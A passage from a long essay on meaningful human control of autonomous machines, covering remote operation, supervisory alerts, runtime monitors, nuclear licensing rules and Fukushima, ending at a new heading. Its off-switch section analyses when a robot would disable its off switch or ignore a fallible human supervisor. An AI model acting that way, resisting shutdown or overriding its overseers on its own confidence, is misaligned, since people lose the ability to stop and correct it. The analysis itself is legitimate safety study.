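Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always single out one best action. Suppose a rescue robot can reach either of two trapped miners first, and the reasons for each are equally good or too different to compare. Requiring the robot to respond to the relevant reasons does not settle which miner the engineers should program it to choose. Kozlovski treats this as a gap in the theory of meaningful human control, but supporters of human command could argue that, since someone has to choose, it should be a rescue chief who can explain her choice to the families and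 answer for it.

She can do this only if the choice is really hers. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. He argues that declaring the driver responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition unless she had the right training and the car made it feasible for her to act. The human-factors researcher Gunhild Sætren, whom Ocean Autonomy quotes, similarly requires authority, awareness of the situation, time and a real ability to intervene. An employer can grant authority, but the rest depends on the equipment, for which there are two main designs.

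### Remote operation

*Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged Spot robot equipped to inspect illegal drug laboratories, where police officers may encounter toxic or explosive chemicals. Two wide-angle cameras at the base of the robot's arm film the room, and a mobile-phone router sends the pictures to the operator, who sees them in depth through a headset. When she moves a hand controller, software moves the robot's gripper to the matching position, and when she leans on a foot plate, the robot walks. Her commands take a direct route to the robot, which shortens the delay, and the cameras show her the result.

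Delay affects a remote operator twice. The picture is already old when she sees it, and the scene has changed again by the time her command arrives. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, a truck travelling at 10 metres a second covers 1.5 metres before an obstacle shows on her screen and another 1.5 metres before the brakes receive her command, plus the distance it covers while she reacts. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American driverless-car companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds at the five companies that gave figures, and one company reported a worst case of 500. Most of the seven companies use remote staff to advise the cars, which tolerates more delay than steering does.

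An operator can cope with delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then making another. This slow method works for an arm in a glovebox but not for a truck on a slope.

Cameras also limit what a remote operator knows. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes how rescuers sent robots under the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. Dust and poor light hid much of the scene, and the operators, who were exhausted and short of sleep, made mistakes. A worker on the spot would also have been tired, but she could have looked around for herself.

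If the link fails altogether, a purely remote-controlled robot is stranded, so most designs add some autonomy as a fail-safe. The police robot can walk back into radio range by itself. Several driverless-car companies told Markey's office that their vehicles pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time, though this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place on its own.

Chiou and colleagues also found that operators who could switch between steering a robot and letting it navigate did better than operators limited to one mode. In a simulation, performance improved further when the software could also switch modes. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software sometimes took control back from each other. An operator has less command of a robot when its software can override her, even if the software picks a better route.

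### Why disaster robots have stayed under remote control

When the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down in 2011, workers drove military-grade robots through the damaged buildings after only brief training. Some of the robots had autonomous functions, but Chiou and colleagues report that the responders didn't trust these functions and steered manually. The operators were at a distance from the reactors but still exposed to radiation, and they sometimes worked for many hours in protective suits while their radiation alarms went off.

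Chiou and colleagues give three reasons why such robots remained mostly remote-controlled a decade later. A half-collapsed building is disorderly and keeps changing. The work requires human abilities, such as talking to victims or judging from limited information whether they are alive. Industries in which accidents are catastrophic also tend to be conservative and distrust autonomous machines. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) likewise cites a lack of trust and the limits of the technology as reasons.

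Only the first two reasons are evidence that a person does the job better. Distrust may be wise, since a nuclear operator who waits for proof will avoid some disasters, but it can also persist after the problem that caused it is fixed. Sometimes distrust becomes a formal rule. Robot teams can help map areas due for dismantling at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, and *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) reports that the site's safety case requires human oversight of this mapping. A person has to be able to override the robots when their automatic behaviour would miss data the planners need.

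Remote control has reduced exposure at Fukushima. The fuel pool of reactor No. 2 is on a floor where radiation reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). At the higher figure, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, a common yearly limit for radiation workers, in four hours. In June 2026, the plant's owner, TEPCO, began lifting the pool's 615 fuel assemblies out with a remotely controlled crane.

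Work inside the reactor is much slower. In October TEPCO put a robotic arm through an opening in the containment vessel to take pictures and cut away rails and cables with water jets. It expected the job to take about half a year. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that about 0.9 grams of melted debris has been removed so far. The radiation, the wreckage and the cautious plan probably all slow the work, and an autonomous arm would also have to clear the rails.

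### From an alert to an override

In the other design, the machine acts on its own and a supervisor "on the loop" steps in when needed. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, distinguish management by consent, in which the operator must approve an action, from management by exception, in which she reacts to problems. They prefer consent because it keeps her mentally engaged, except when there is almost no time to respond. Management by exception saves her far more work, but she then depends entirely on the alert to know when to step in.

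The software raises an alarm when a sensor reading departs from what it expects. The supervisor notices the alarm, works out what is wrong and chooses a response, and her command travels back to the machine, which stops or changes course. The alarm may come late because automation can hide a growing fault. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software keeps the boat in position by adding engine power, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit and the system fails suddenly. They want the software to show the supervisor that it is compensating, and how fast the problem is growing, before the system fails.

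For the intervention to work, all the steps together have to take less time than the harm does:

**detect + understand + decide + link + machine response < time to harm**

Suppose a driverless ore truck is ten seconds from a stretch of road whose edge has begun to crumble. The figures are invented.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The alarm sounds and the supervisor notices it | 4 |
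| Understand | She finds the right camera and sees the broken edge | 5 |
| Decide | She chooses to stop the truck | 2 |
| Link | Her command reaches the truck | 1 |
| Machine response | The brakes stop it | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

The operator is four seconds too late, although she did everything right. A perfect link would save only one of those seconds. Practice might shorten the time she needs to understand and decide, but she would have to cut it from seven seconds to less than three. Giving her more time would be easier. If the truck halved its speed as soon as its sensors detected something odd, it would take about 20 seconds to reach the edge, and she needs only 14.

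Drilling engineers use a version of this idea called Safe Mode Management, which Rodica Mihai of the research institute NORCE explained to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. When something unexpected happens in an automated drilling operation, the method puts the system into a temporary safe state instead of shutting it down abruptly or leaving the operator with the whole problem. The operator then has time to understand the situation before she takes over. She can stay in command only because the system can keep itself safe for a while without her.

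When a person must approve a machine's actions, the time this takes matters only where waiting is dangerous. A machine can usually wait at a tunnel entrance for approval to go in, but it usually can't wait for approval to fire at an incoming missile.

In deep space, communication delay alone can prevent a person from commanding an operation in real time. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues described a mission with a communication lag of an hour or more and operations that lasted a few minutes. Neither training nor a better screen could let a person on Earth direct those operations as they happened. She could still choose the goal beforehand, much as the mine drone's engineers chose where it should land.

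### How many machines one person can supervise

One supervisor per machine may be affordable at a damaged reactor, but a mine or a taxi company will want her to look after several. Engineers estimate how many with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, helped to develop. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, state it roughly as:

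**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 9/3 + 1 = 4. The supervisor spends three minutes on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

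In this schedule the operator is always busy, and the formula in effect assumes that the robots need her one after another. If all four need her at once, the last one waits nine minutes before she looks at it. If the robots can stop safely, the wait may only delay the work, but otherwise the schedule provides no protection.

Average figures can make supervising robots look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle small objects would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. The estimate extrapolates from one robot, and according to the paper, such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

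Autonomous machines are most likely to need help at the same time when something affects all of them, which is also when help matters most. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Some stalled taxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

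Waymo later reported its staffing in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all the vehicles were on the road, the formula would require each to run alone for 42 times as long as an assistant took to answer an average request. The assistants answer requests rather than monitoring the vehicles continuously, and the driving software can reject their advice. This is looser than supervision on the loop, because nobody watches for problems the car fails to recognize. The advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

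Fan-out, the estimate of how many robots one person can supervise, tends to be too high even when robots don't call for help simultaneously. When a supervisor switches to another robot, she first has to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling while she does. Olsen and Goodrich add that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because she has more to remember. A study in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper distinguishes between how long a robot can work alone and how long its supervisor believes it can. A supervisor who underestimates this time will check on her robots too often and manage fewer of them.

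One remedy, described in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), is to let each robot decide whether to interrupt the operator or try to resolve the difficulty alone. This shortens the queue of requests, but it also means that software decides when the person in command is consulted.

### What practitioners prefer

The police robot gave its intended users a choice. Meijer and colleagues invited four officers from the Dutch National Police, all of whom worked on finding and dismantling drug laboratories, to a mock laboratory that the police use for training. The robot offered four levels of autonomy:

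1. It chooses where to go and how to get there.
2. The operator chooses the destination and the robot plans the route.
3. The operator picks a single behaviour, such as opening a door.
4. The operator steers every movement.

After five minutes of instruction, the officers supervised the robot while it searched for three hazards, and twice took over to put a bottle of "toxic chemical" into a waste box. They liked being able to change levels of autonomy and to take control as a fallback. They also valued some of the autonomous features, including markers for rooms they had missed and the robot's ability to drive itself back to the start. But the design put autonomy first, which they considered a big step from how they used robots at the time. They felt more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second".

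Four officers in one exercise are a very small sample, and they were comparing a new system with a familiar one. The control station was also in the same room as the robot, so they did not have to work at a real distance. Still, they were fairly specific about wanting the robot to do the tedious driving and rescue itself when the link failed, while they decided what to do about the chemicals. This is close to the division of labour Brooks and Sheridan had recommended for undersea arms, except that the officers wanted to start from manual control.

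The space professionals, by contrast, expected and mostly welcomed more autonomy, and some of their reasons for still involving people had nothing to do with safety. One said that astronauts on a long mission got a task the system didn't need them to do, so that they would feel involved. Practitioners' preferences are good evidence of what they will accept and use, but weaker evidence of what prevents accidents.

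The nuclear industry may be about to relax its preference for remote control. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to use robots under the autonomous control of AI at Fukushima. Candidates include survey drones and robotic arms that cut and remove pipes. The economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen. TEPCO hopes to start removing debris in bulk from reactor No. 3 in 2037, and people can hardly enter the areas that must be cleared first.

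## The case for machines that are safe without intervention

Safe Mode Management lets a drilling operator stay in command because the system keeps itself safe while she works out what has gone wrong. Supporters of the third position go further, arguing that if engineers can build a machine that stays safe for a minute without help, they should try to build one that stays safe for as long as necessary, so that losing the operator matters little.

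In the break-even formula, R > NcL, this means reducing L, the average number of deaths from an error that nobody catches. In the invented example, removing the person from the site caused 1.6 deaths. If a better design cut L from 0.1 to 0.01, removing her would cause only 0.16. It would then hardly matter how good she had been at catching errors, which helps because that skill is so hard to measure.

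People still control a machine like this, but they do so in advance, by deciding where it may operate, what it must never do and how it responds when something breaks. An engineer with months to test a truck's response to a broken road edge will probably choose better than a supervisor with ten seconds and one camera. But the engineer has to choose without knowing what will happen, and most objections to the third position come from that.

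### What a machine does after a fault

A fail-safe machine goes into a safe state without human action after a fault or a lost connection. On many heavy trucks, for example, air pressure holds the parking brake off against a spring. If the air leaks out, the spring applies the brake and stops the truck, even if nobody notices the leak.

Some machines need to be fail-operational, which means that they keep doing their job after a fault. If a mine's main fan stops, for example, gas may build up around the people below, so engineers usually install a spare. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety systems for autonomous machines, points out that spares offer little protection against a design fault that they share, which is a common problem with machine learning. Two copies of the same vision program will probably miss the same obstacle. A camera and a radar are less likely to both miss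 it, because they work in different ways.

Graceful degradation is a compromise in which the machine carries on but does less. A truck that loses one of its sensors might continue at half speed. When the mine drone loses its signal, it flies back without finishing the inspection, which is graceful degradation, and then lands, which is fail-safe.

### How a runtime monitor works

Mistakes in the main control software are much harder to protect against than a simple fault like a leaking air line, especially if the software has learned from examples, because engineers can't check in advance what it will do in every situation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" if its probability is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night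 would take 114 years to cover that many hours, so testing alone can't show that a new controller meets that standard.

A runtime monitor makes it possible to use the controller anyway. Engineers add a simple component, which they can check thoroughly, between the complicated software and the motors. In the most common version, the Simplex architecture, it works like this:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as driving on at the same speed.
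2. The monitor predicts what state the machine will be in a moment later if it carries out the action.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller, taking over from there, could still bring the machine to a safe state without crossing any limit.
4. If the backup could do so, the action goes ahead.
5. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the action and the backup takes over.
6. The main controller gets control back once the machine meets a set condition, such as being clear of the obstacle, or once a person has reset it.

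Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the backup can rescue it. Any action that passes the check leaves the machine in another such state. The machine doesn't carry out an action that fails the check, so the backup can still rescue it. By repeating this argument for each step, engineers can prove that the backup can always rescue the machine, whatever the main controller proposes.

The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the controller could be a neural network, a program full of bugs or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't need to repeat the proof when they change the main controller, which is a large advantage for software that a company updates often.

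The proof depends on the monitor and the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the main controller. If all three programs run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the machine loses its protection just when it needs it. The prediction in step 2 also has to be accurate, but a real machine never behaves exactly like its model. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend using monitors in addition to having some confidence in the main controller, not as a substitute for it.

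### When the monitor has to act

A machine can be within all its limits and still be certain to cross one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, but has not yet hit anything. A monitor that waited for the machine to reach a limit would act too late, so it has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this switching rule as the critical part of the design, because the rule must keep the machine safe without interrupting the main controller more than necessary.

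For a vehicle heading towards an edge, the rule comes from school physics:

**distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)**

Suppose a driverless ore truck is travelling at 15 metres a second, and its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 3 metres a second every second. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it begins to slow and 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 45 metres from the edge. If the monitor waits until the truck is 44 metres away, the truck will still be moving when it reaches the edge, even though nothing looks wrong at that distance.

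Even 45 metres is slightly too late for a real monitor, because it checks the truck only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, the truck can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor needs to act at 46.5 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of adding a margin based on how fast the machine's state can change and the time between checks.

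The distance also varies a lot with conditions, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Metres before braking starts | Metres while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 15 m/s | 7.5 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Dry road, half the speed | 3.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Wet road, braking at 2 m/s² | 7.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 |
| Dry road, remote supervisor | 187.5 | 37.5 | 225 |

The supervisor in the last row takes 12 seconds to get a command to the truck, as in the earlier example, and the brakes then take another half second. Her truck has the same brakes as the others, so the monitor's only advantage over her is that it reacts sooner.

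A monitor can fail on the wet road. If its designer assumed a dry road, it will act at 45 metres, and the truck will go over the edge at nearly 9 metres a second. The designer could assume the worst road conditions all year, but then the truck would often brake unnecessarily. This mostly costs money in a mine, but in a fighter jet an unnecessary intervention can lead the pilot to switch the monitor off.

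### A monitor that rescues pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. The instructor understood the problem and chose the right response, but he could act only by radio, and the student couldn't hear him. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

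Auto GCAS is a runtime monitor for a jet whose main controller is a human pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it locates the jet by GPS and compares its predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The F-16's backup controller can perform only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system partly because they would have flown the same manoeuvre themselves.

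The developers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The order makes sense because a pilot who finds the system annoying can turn it off. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would lead most pilots to turn it off. To find out how long the system could wait before intervening, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying.

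Automatic ground collision avoidance has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because it is more recent. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, so the system addresses the main danger. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the number of saves can't confirm that without a count of the crashes that still happened.

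Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a monitor can succeed where both a pilot and a supervisor fail. But its backup was easy to build, because a jet about to hit the ground can nearly always escape upwards. A drone in a tunnel has no similar escape route because there is rock on every side. Auto GCAS also leaves the pilot in the aircraft, so it doesn't reduce her exposure, and if she has passed out, she still has to wake up and land.

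### Nuclear plants that do not count on their operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given the clearest official version of the third position. In March 2026 it issued Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The commission's earlier rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, and it expects that developers of other designs will not have to ask for exemptions under the new ones (NRC, 2026).

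Part 53 separates plants that need their operators to act in an accident from "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which don't. Mitigation here means limiting the consequences of an accident. In the government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria, which in plainer words are:

1. The plant must meet its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
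2. The risk assessment must show the same for the particular events that it covers.
3. When designers divide the plant's functions between people and equipment, no function that safety requires may depend on people.
4. The safety features must keep working even if people make believable mistakes, and must not need anyone to operate them by hand when equipment fails.
5. The plant must not need any important human action to provide adequate defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection in case one fails.

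The criteria concern "credited" human action, meaning action the designer counts on when arguing that the plant is safe. Operators may still help in an accident, but the plant has to be safe enough if they don't.

Criterion 4 goes further than the others because it also protects the plant from its operators. An operator who is able to intervene may do the wrong thing, as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979 when they cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC requires designers to consider the errors that operators introduce, which supporters of human command tend to leave out when they count the errors that people catch.

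Operator licensing changes too. At a plant that depends on operators, each one must apply for a licence, pass an examination, see a doctor every two years and renew the licence after six. At a self-reliant plant, a general licence covers anyone whose job may involve working the controls, as long as they follow the restrictions. The law firm Perkins Coie says these "generally licensed reactor operators" replace individually licensed ones. The plant must still train and test them in programmes that the NRC approves.

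But the NRC still requires self-reliant plants to have staff. The full rule, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and controls that let them begin a shutdown immediately from where they are. It also requires plants to have an engineer available to advise operators in situations that their procedures and training don't cover. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows an operator to approve breaking the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, if the public need protection immediately and no permitted action would clearly protect them as well.

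Keeping operators at a plant designed to be safe without them is more sensible than removing them because the design is good. The plant has to stay safe on its own in the accidents its designers analysed, and the operators are there for accidents the designers didn't think of. Having both costs more than having either alone, which is presumably why companies want to go further in removing operators from small reactors.

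### Microreactors without an operator on site

The NRC published a proposal for such reactors, Part 57, on 1 May 2026. It covers microreactors, which a company could build and fuel in a factory, and other reactors with similarly low risks. *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include features and programmes for operating a reactor remotely or autonomously. It would adjust staffing rules to fit operators' smaller role and replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

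The public had until 15 June to comment on the proposal. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects the commission asked specific questions about, so those provisions seem particularly open to change in a final rule.

The case for the proposal is that little could go wrong with these reactors. Many microreactors would cool themselves by gravity and natural convection. Power Magazine explains that the NRC could therefore analyse only the worst accident imaginable, instead of a long list of possible ones. This approach deals well with unforeseen events, because if even the worst accident would do little harm, it doesn't matter much which accident happens or whether anyone saw it coming. But it depends on an accurate estimate of the worst accident, and accuracy matters more because the proposal would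 allow reactors in populated areas.

If a fleet's reactors are identical, they also share any design fault, and an earthquake or a bad software update could affect many of them at once. One operator can look after a fleet only if the reactors almost never need her, as the Waymo assistants discovered when the traffic lights went out. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* supports matching regulation to risk, but it too warns that much depends on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

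### Fukushima's isolation valves

A state that is safe under one hazard may be dangerous under another. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a fail-safe feature worked as designed and contributed to the plant's first meltdown.

Reactor No. 1 had two isolation condensers, which were large tanks of water high in the reactor building. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in the tanks, condensed, and ran back down by gravity, so the cooling needed no pumps. But if a pipe broke, radioactive steam could escape, so the designers fitted isolation valves and a circuit that closed them when it detected a break. They also made the circuit fail-safe, so that it sent the same closing signal if it lost power.

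Then the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out power to the controls. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded in 2011 that the loss of power triggered the signal to close the valves, which then closed wholly or partly. This protected against a leaking pipe but left the plant with almost no cooling. Some of the valves were inside the containment vessel, where nobody could open them by hand, and for hours the managers believed that the condensers were still working.

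As the fuel overheated, pressure rose in the containment vessel, and operators had to release steam before the vessel failed. Without power, they couldn't open the vents from the control room. On 12 March, workers went into the dark reactor building, one of the most dangerous places on the site, to open them by hand. They had to go in partly because of a safety feature that needed no human action. One team opened a valve, but the next turned back because the radiation was too high.

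The designers' default was not obviously wrong. Valves that stayed open when the power failed would have kept the reactor cool, but if a pipe had also broken, they would have let radioactive steam out. To set the valves correctly in both emergencies, the circuit would have had to distinguish between them, and it needed power to do that.

The accident matters for microreactors because the isolation condensers also relied on gravity and natural circulation. The case for passive cooling is much stronger when no valve can shut it off. Even if a design needs no pumps, a regulator should still ask what else has to be open, closed or intact for the cooling to work.

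As part of its response to the accident, the NRC issued *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), which requires American plants to prepare for events their designers had not allowed for and to have reliable instruments on their spent-fuel pools. Better instruments are useful mainly if someone is there to read them.

### Nowhere safe to stop

Unlike a truck, an aeroplane can't stop, and a hospital ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Hobbs and colleagues describe substitutes for stopping, such as a backup that puts a plane into a circle clear of obstacles, or a spacecraft into an orbit that never meets another one. The spacecraft can coast without using fuel, but the plane is safe only until its fuel runs out, so circling gives a person or another system time to do something else. A ventilator has no such substitute, so its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning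 that it keeps working after a fault.

Stopping can be unreliable on the ground too. Driverless haul trucks have stopped and then moved again, and a truck parked on a slope is safe only while its brakes hold.

A machine that faces several hazards at once also needs a way to choose between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave the area where it may fly. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the aircraft may then cross the boundary. A single system that combines the monitors can find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it takes longer to build and costs much more. Auto GCAS has a simpler version of the problem. Pulling up near the ground would ruin every landing, so its designers made it inactive during landings. They also made it inactive when equipment it relies on fails,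 since a faulty navigation system might lead it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. These choices are sensible, but the pilot is unprotected while the system is inactive.

These designers at least knew about the hazards. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and gripping in the right place. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults, the monitors could detect them. But in tests on a physical arm, some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. This is good evidence that monitors catch the faults engineers have in mind, but much weaker evidence that they catch others.

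Engineers can reduce the danger from hazards they didn't anticipate by limiting outcomes instead of listing causes. A monitor that keeps a truck 45 metres from anything solid will stop it for a fallen rock, a parked van or a cow, whether or not anyone listed them as hazards. But the limit covers only what the sensors detect and what the engineer chose to measure. A drone can photograph the mine inspector's wet patch from a safe distance and return without flagging it, because the patch isn't an obstacle.

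### The off-switch game

Since no list of hazards is complete, even a well-designed machine should probably let people stop it. On an ordinary truck, this only requires wiring in a switch. It is harder to ensure with a machine that can reason about its own goals, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving them, and it may be able to bypass the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such a machine would have a reason not to disable the switch.

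"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot considering an action worth u to a person, where doing nothing is worth 0. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure whether u is positive or negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The person knows u, so she allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if u is negative.

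If the robot decides alone, it has to rely on E[u], the average of the possible values of u. It acts only if that average is positive, so the expected value is max(E[u], 0). If it defers, the person makes the better choice in each case, and the expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. Deferring is never worse, and it is better whenever u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a rescue robot could lift a beam off a trapped miner. It estimates a 60% chance that lifting will free him, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance that lifting will bring down more rock, which is worth −10. The expected value of lifting is 2, so a robot deciding alone lifts the beam. If it first asks a rescue chief who can tell which case it is, she allows the lift in the 60% of cases where lifting will free him and stops it in the rest. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so asking her adds 4.

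The advantage of asking shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, the robot can expect 6 − 10e from asking her. At 20% errors, asking is worth only 2 more than deciding alone, and at 40% the two are worth the same. The table repeats the calculation for robots more confident that lifting will help.

| Robot's confidence | Decides alone | Asks a chief who never errs | Asks a chief who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which asking stops helping |
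|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

In this example, where the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should ask only if the chief is wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 95% sure will do better by ignoring a chief who errs 10% of the time if its confidence is justified, but the result could be terrible if it isn't.

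Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension in a more realistic model, where people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

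Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would ask about everything and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

Asking also helps less when the chief may not answer. If the robot does nothing until the chief replies, and the radio works half the time, the expected value of asking falls from 6 to 3. If the radio works less than a third of the time, the robot does better by deciding alone. The designer could let it act on its own judgement when no reply comes, which is the difference between level 5 and level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Asking then never does worse than deciding alone, apart from the time lost in waiting, but its benefit still shrinks to zero as the radio becomes less reliable.

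The robot therefore has the least reason to defer to a distant supervisor of dangerous work, who sees the site through a camera and may lose the link. This is a reason to improve her view and her radio, and to worry about any machine that calculates whether to obey her. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. A robot with some other goal would have no such reason to defer, however uncertain it was.

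Where they can, engineers should design stop controls that don't depend on the machine's software. A stop button wired directly to a truck's brakes works however the driving software classifies the person pressing it.

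## Epidemics: does protecting health workers require machines that decide?

In an epidemic, the people who pose the hazard also need help. A nurse can catch Ebola from a patient's blood, vomit or faeces, but she has to come close to give him fluids, clean him and notice when he gets worse. Unlike an inspector leaving a mine shaft, a nurse who withdraws from the ward leaves behind someone who needs care.

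The Democratic Republic of the Congo has faced this problem since May 2026, when it declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine or treatment. *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a bulletin from the World Health Organization (WHO), reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths as of 2 December.

Health workers were among the first to fall ill. Xinhua's *DRC ebola outbreak infects 75 medics since May, WHO says* (2026) reports that 17 of the 75 infected health workers had died by 19 June. *Ebola Outbreak ‘Still Evolving’ as Deaths Pass 3,000* (Anderson, 2026) reports that 163 had been infected and 47 had died by early September. Confirmed cases have doubled since then, so both numbers are presumably higher now. Health workers made up about 8% of confirmed cases in June but under 3% in September. Better protection may explain part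 of that fall, but the virus was also spreading outside clinics, which lowers the percentage even if health workers are no safer.

Some of these health workers probably caught the virus outside Ebola wards. In July, WHO blamed poor infection control in ordinary health facilities and exposure in the community. Health Policy Watch's *Fear and Fatigue Grip Congo’s Health Workers as Ebola Response Crumbles* (2026) quotes Victorine Ngwobu Kasemi, director of nursing at a medical centre in Bunia: "no one knows where or when I might get contaminated". A robot could protect her only where somebody already suspected Ebola and had one ready.

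### Robots in the COVID-19 pandemic

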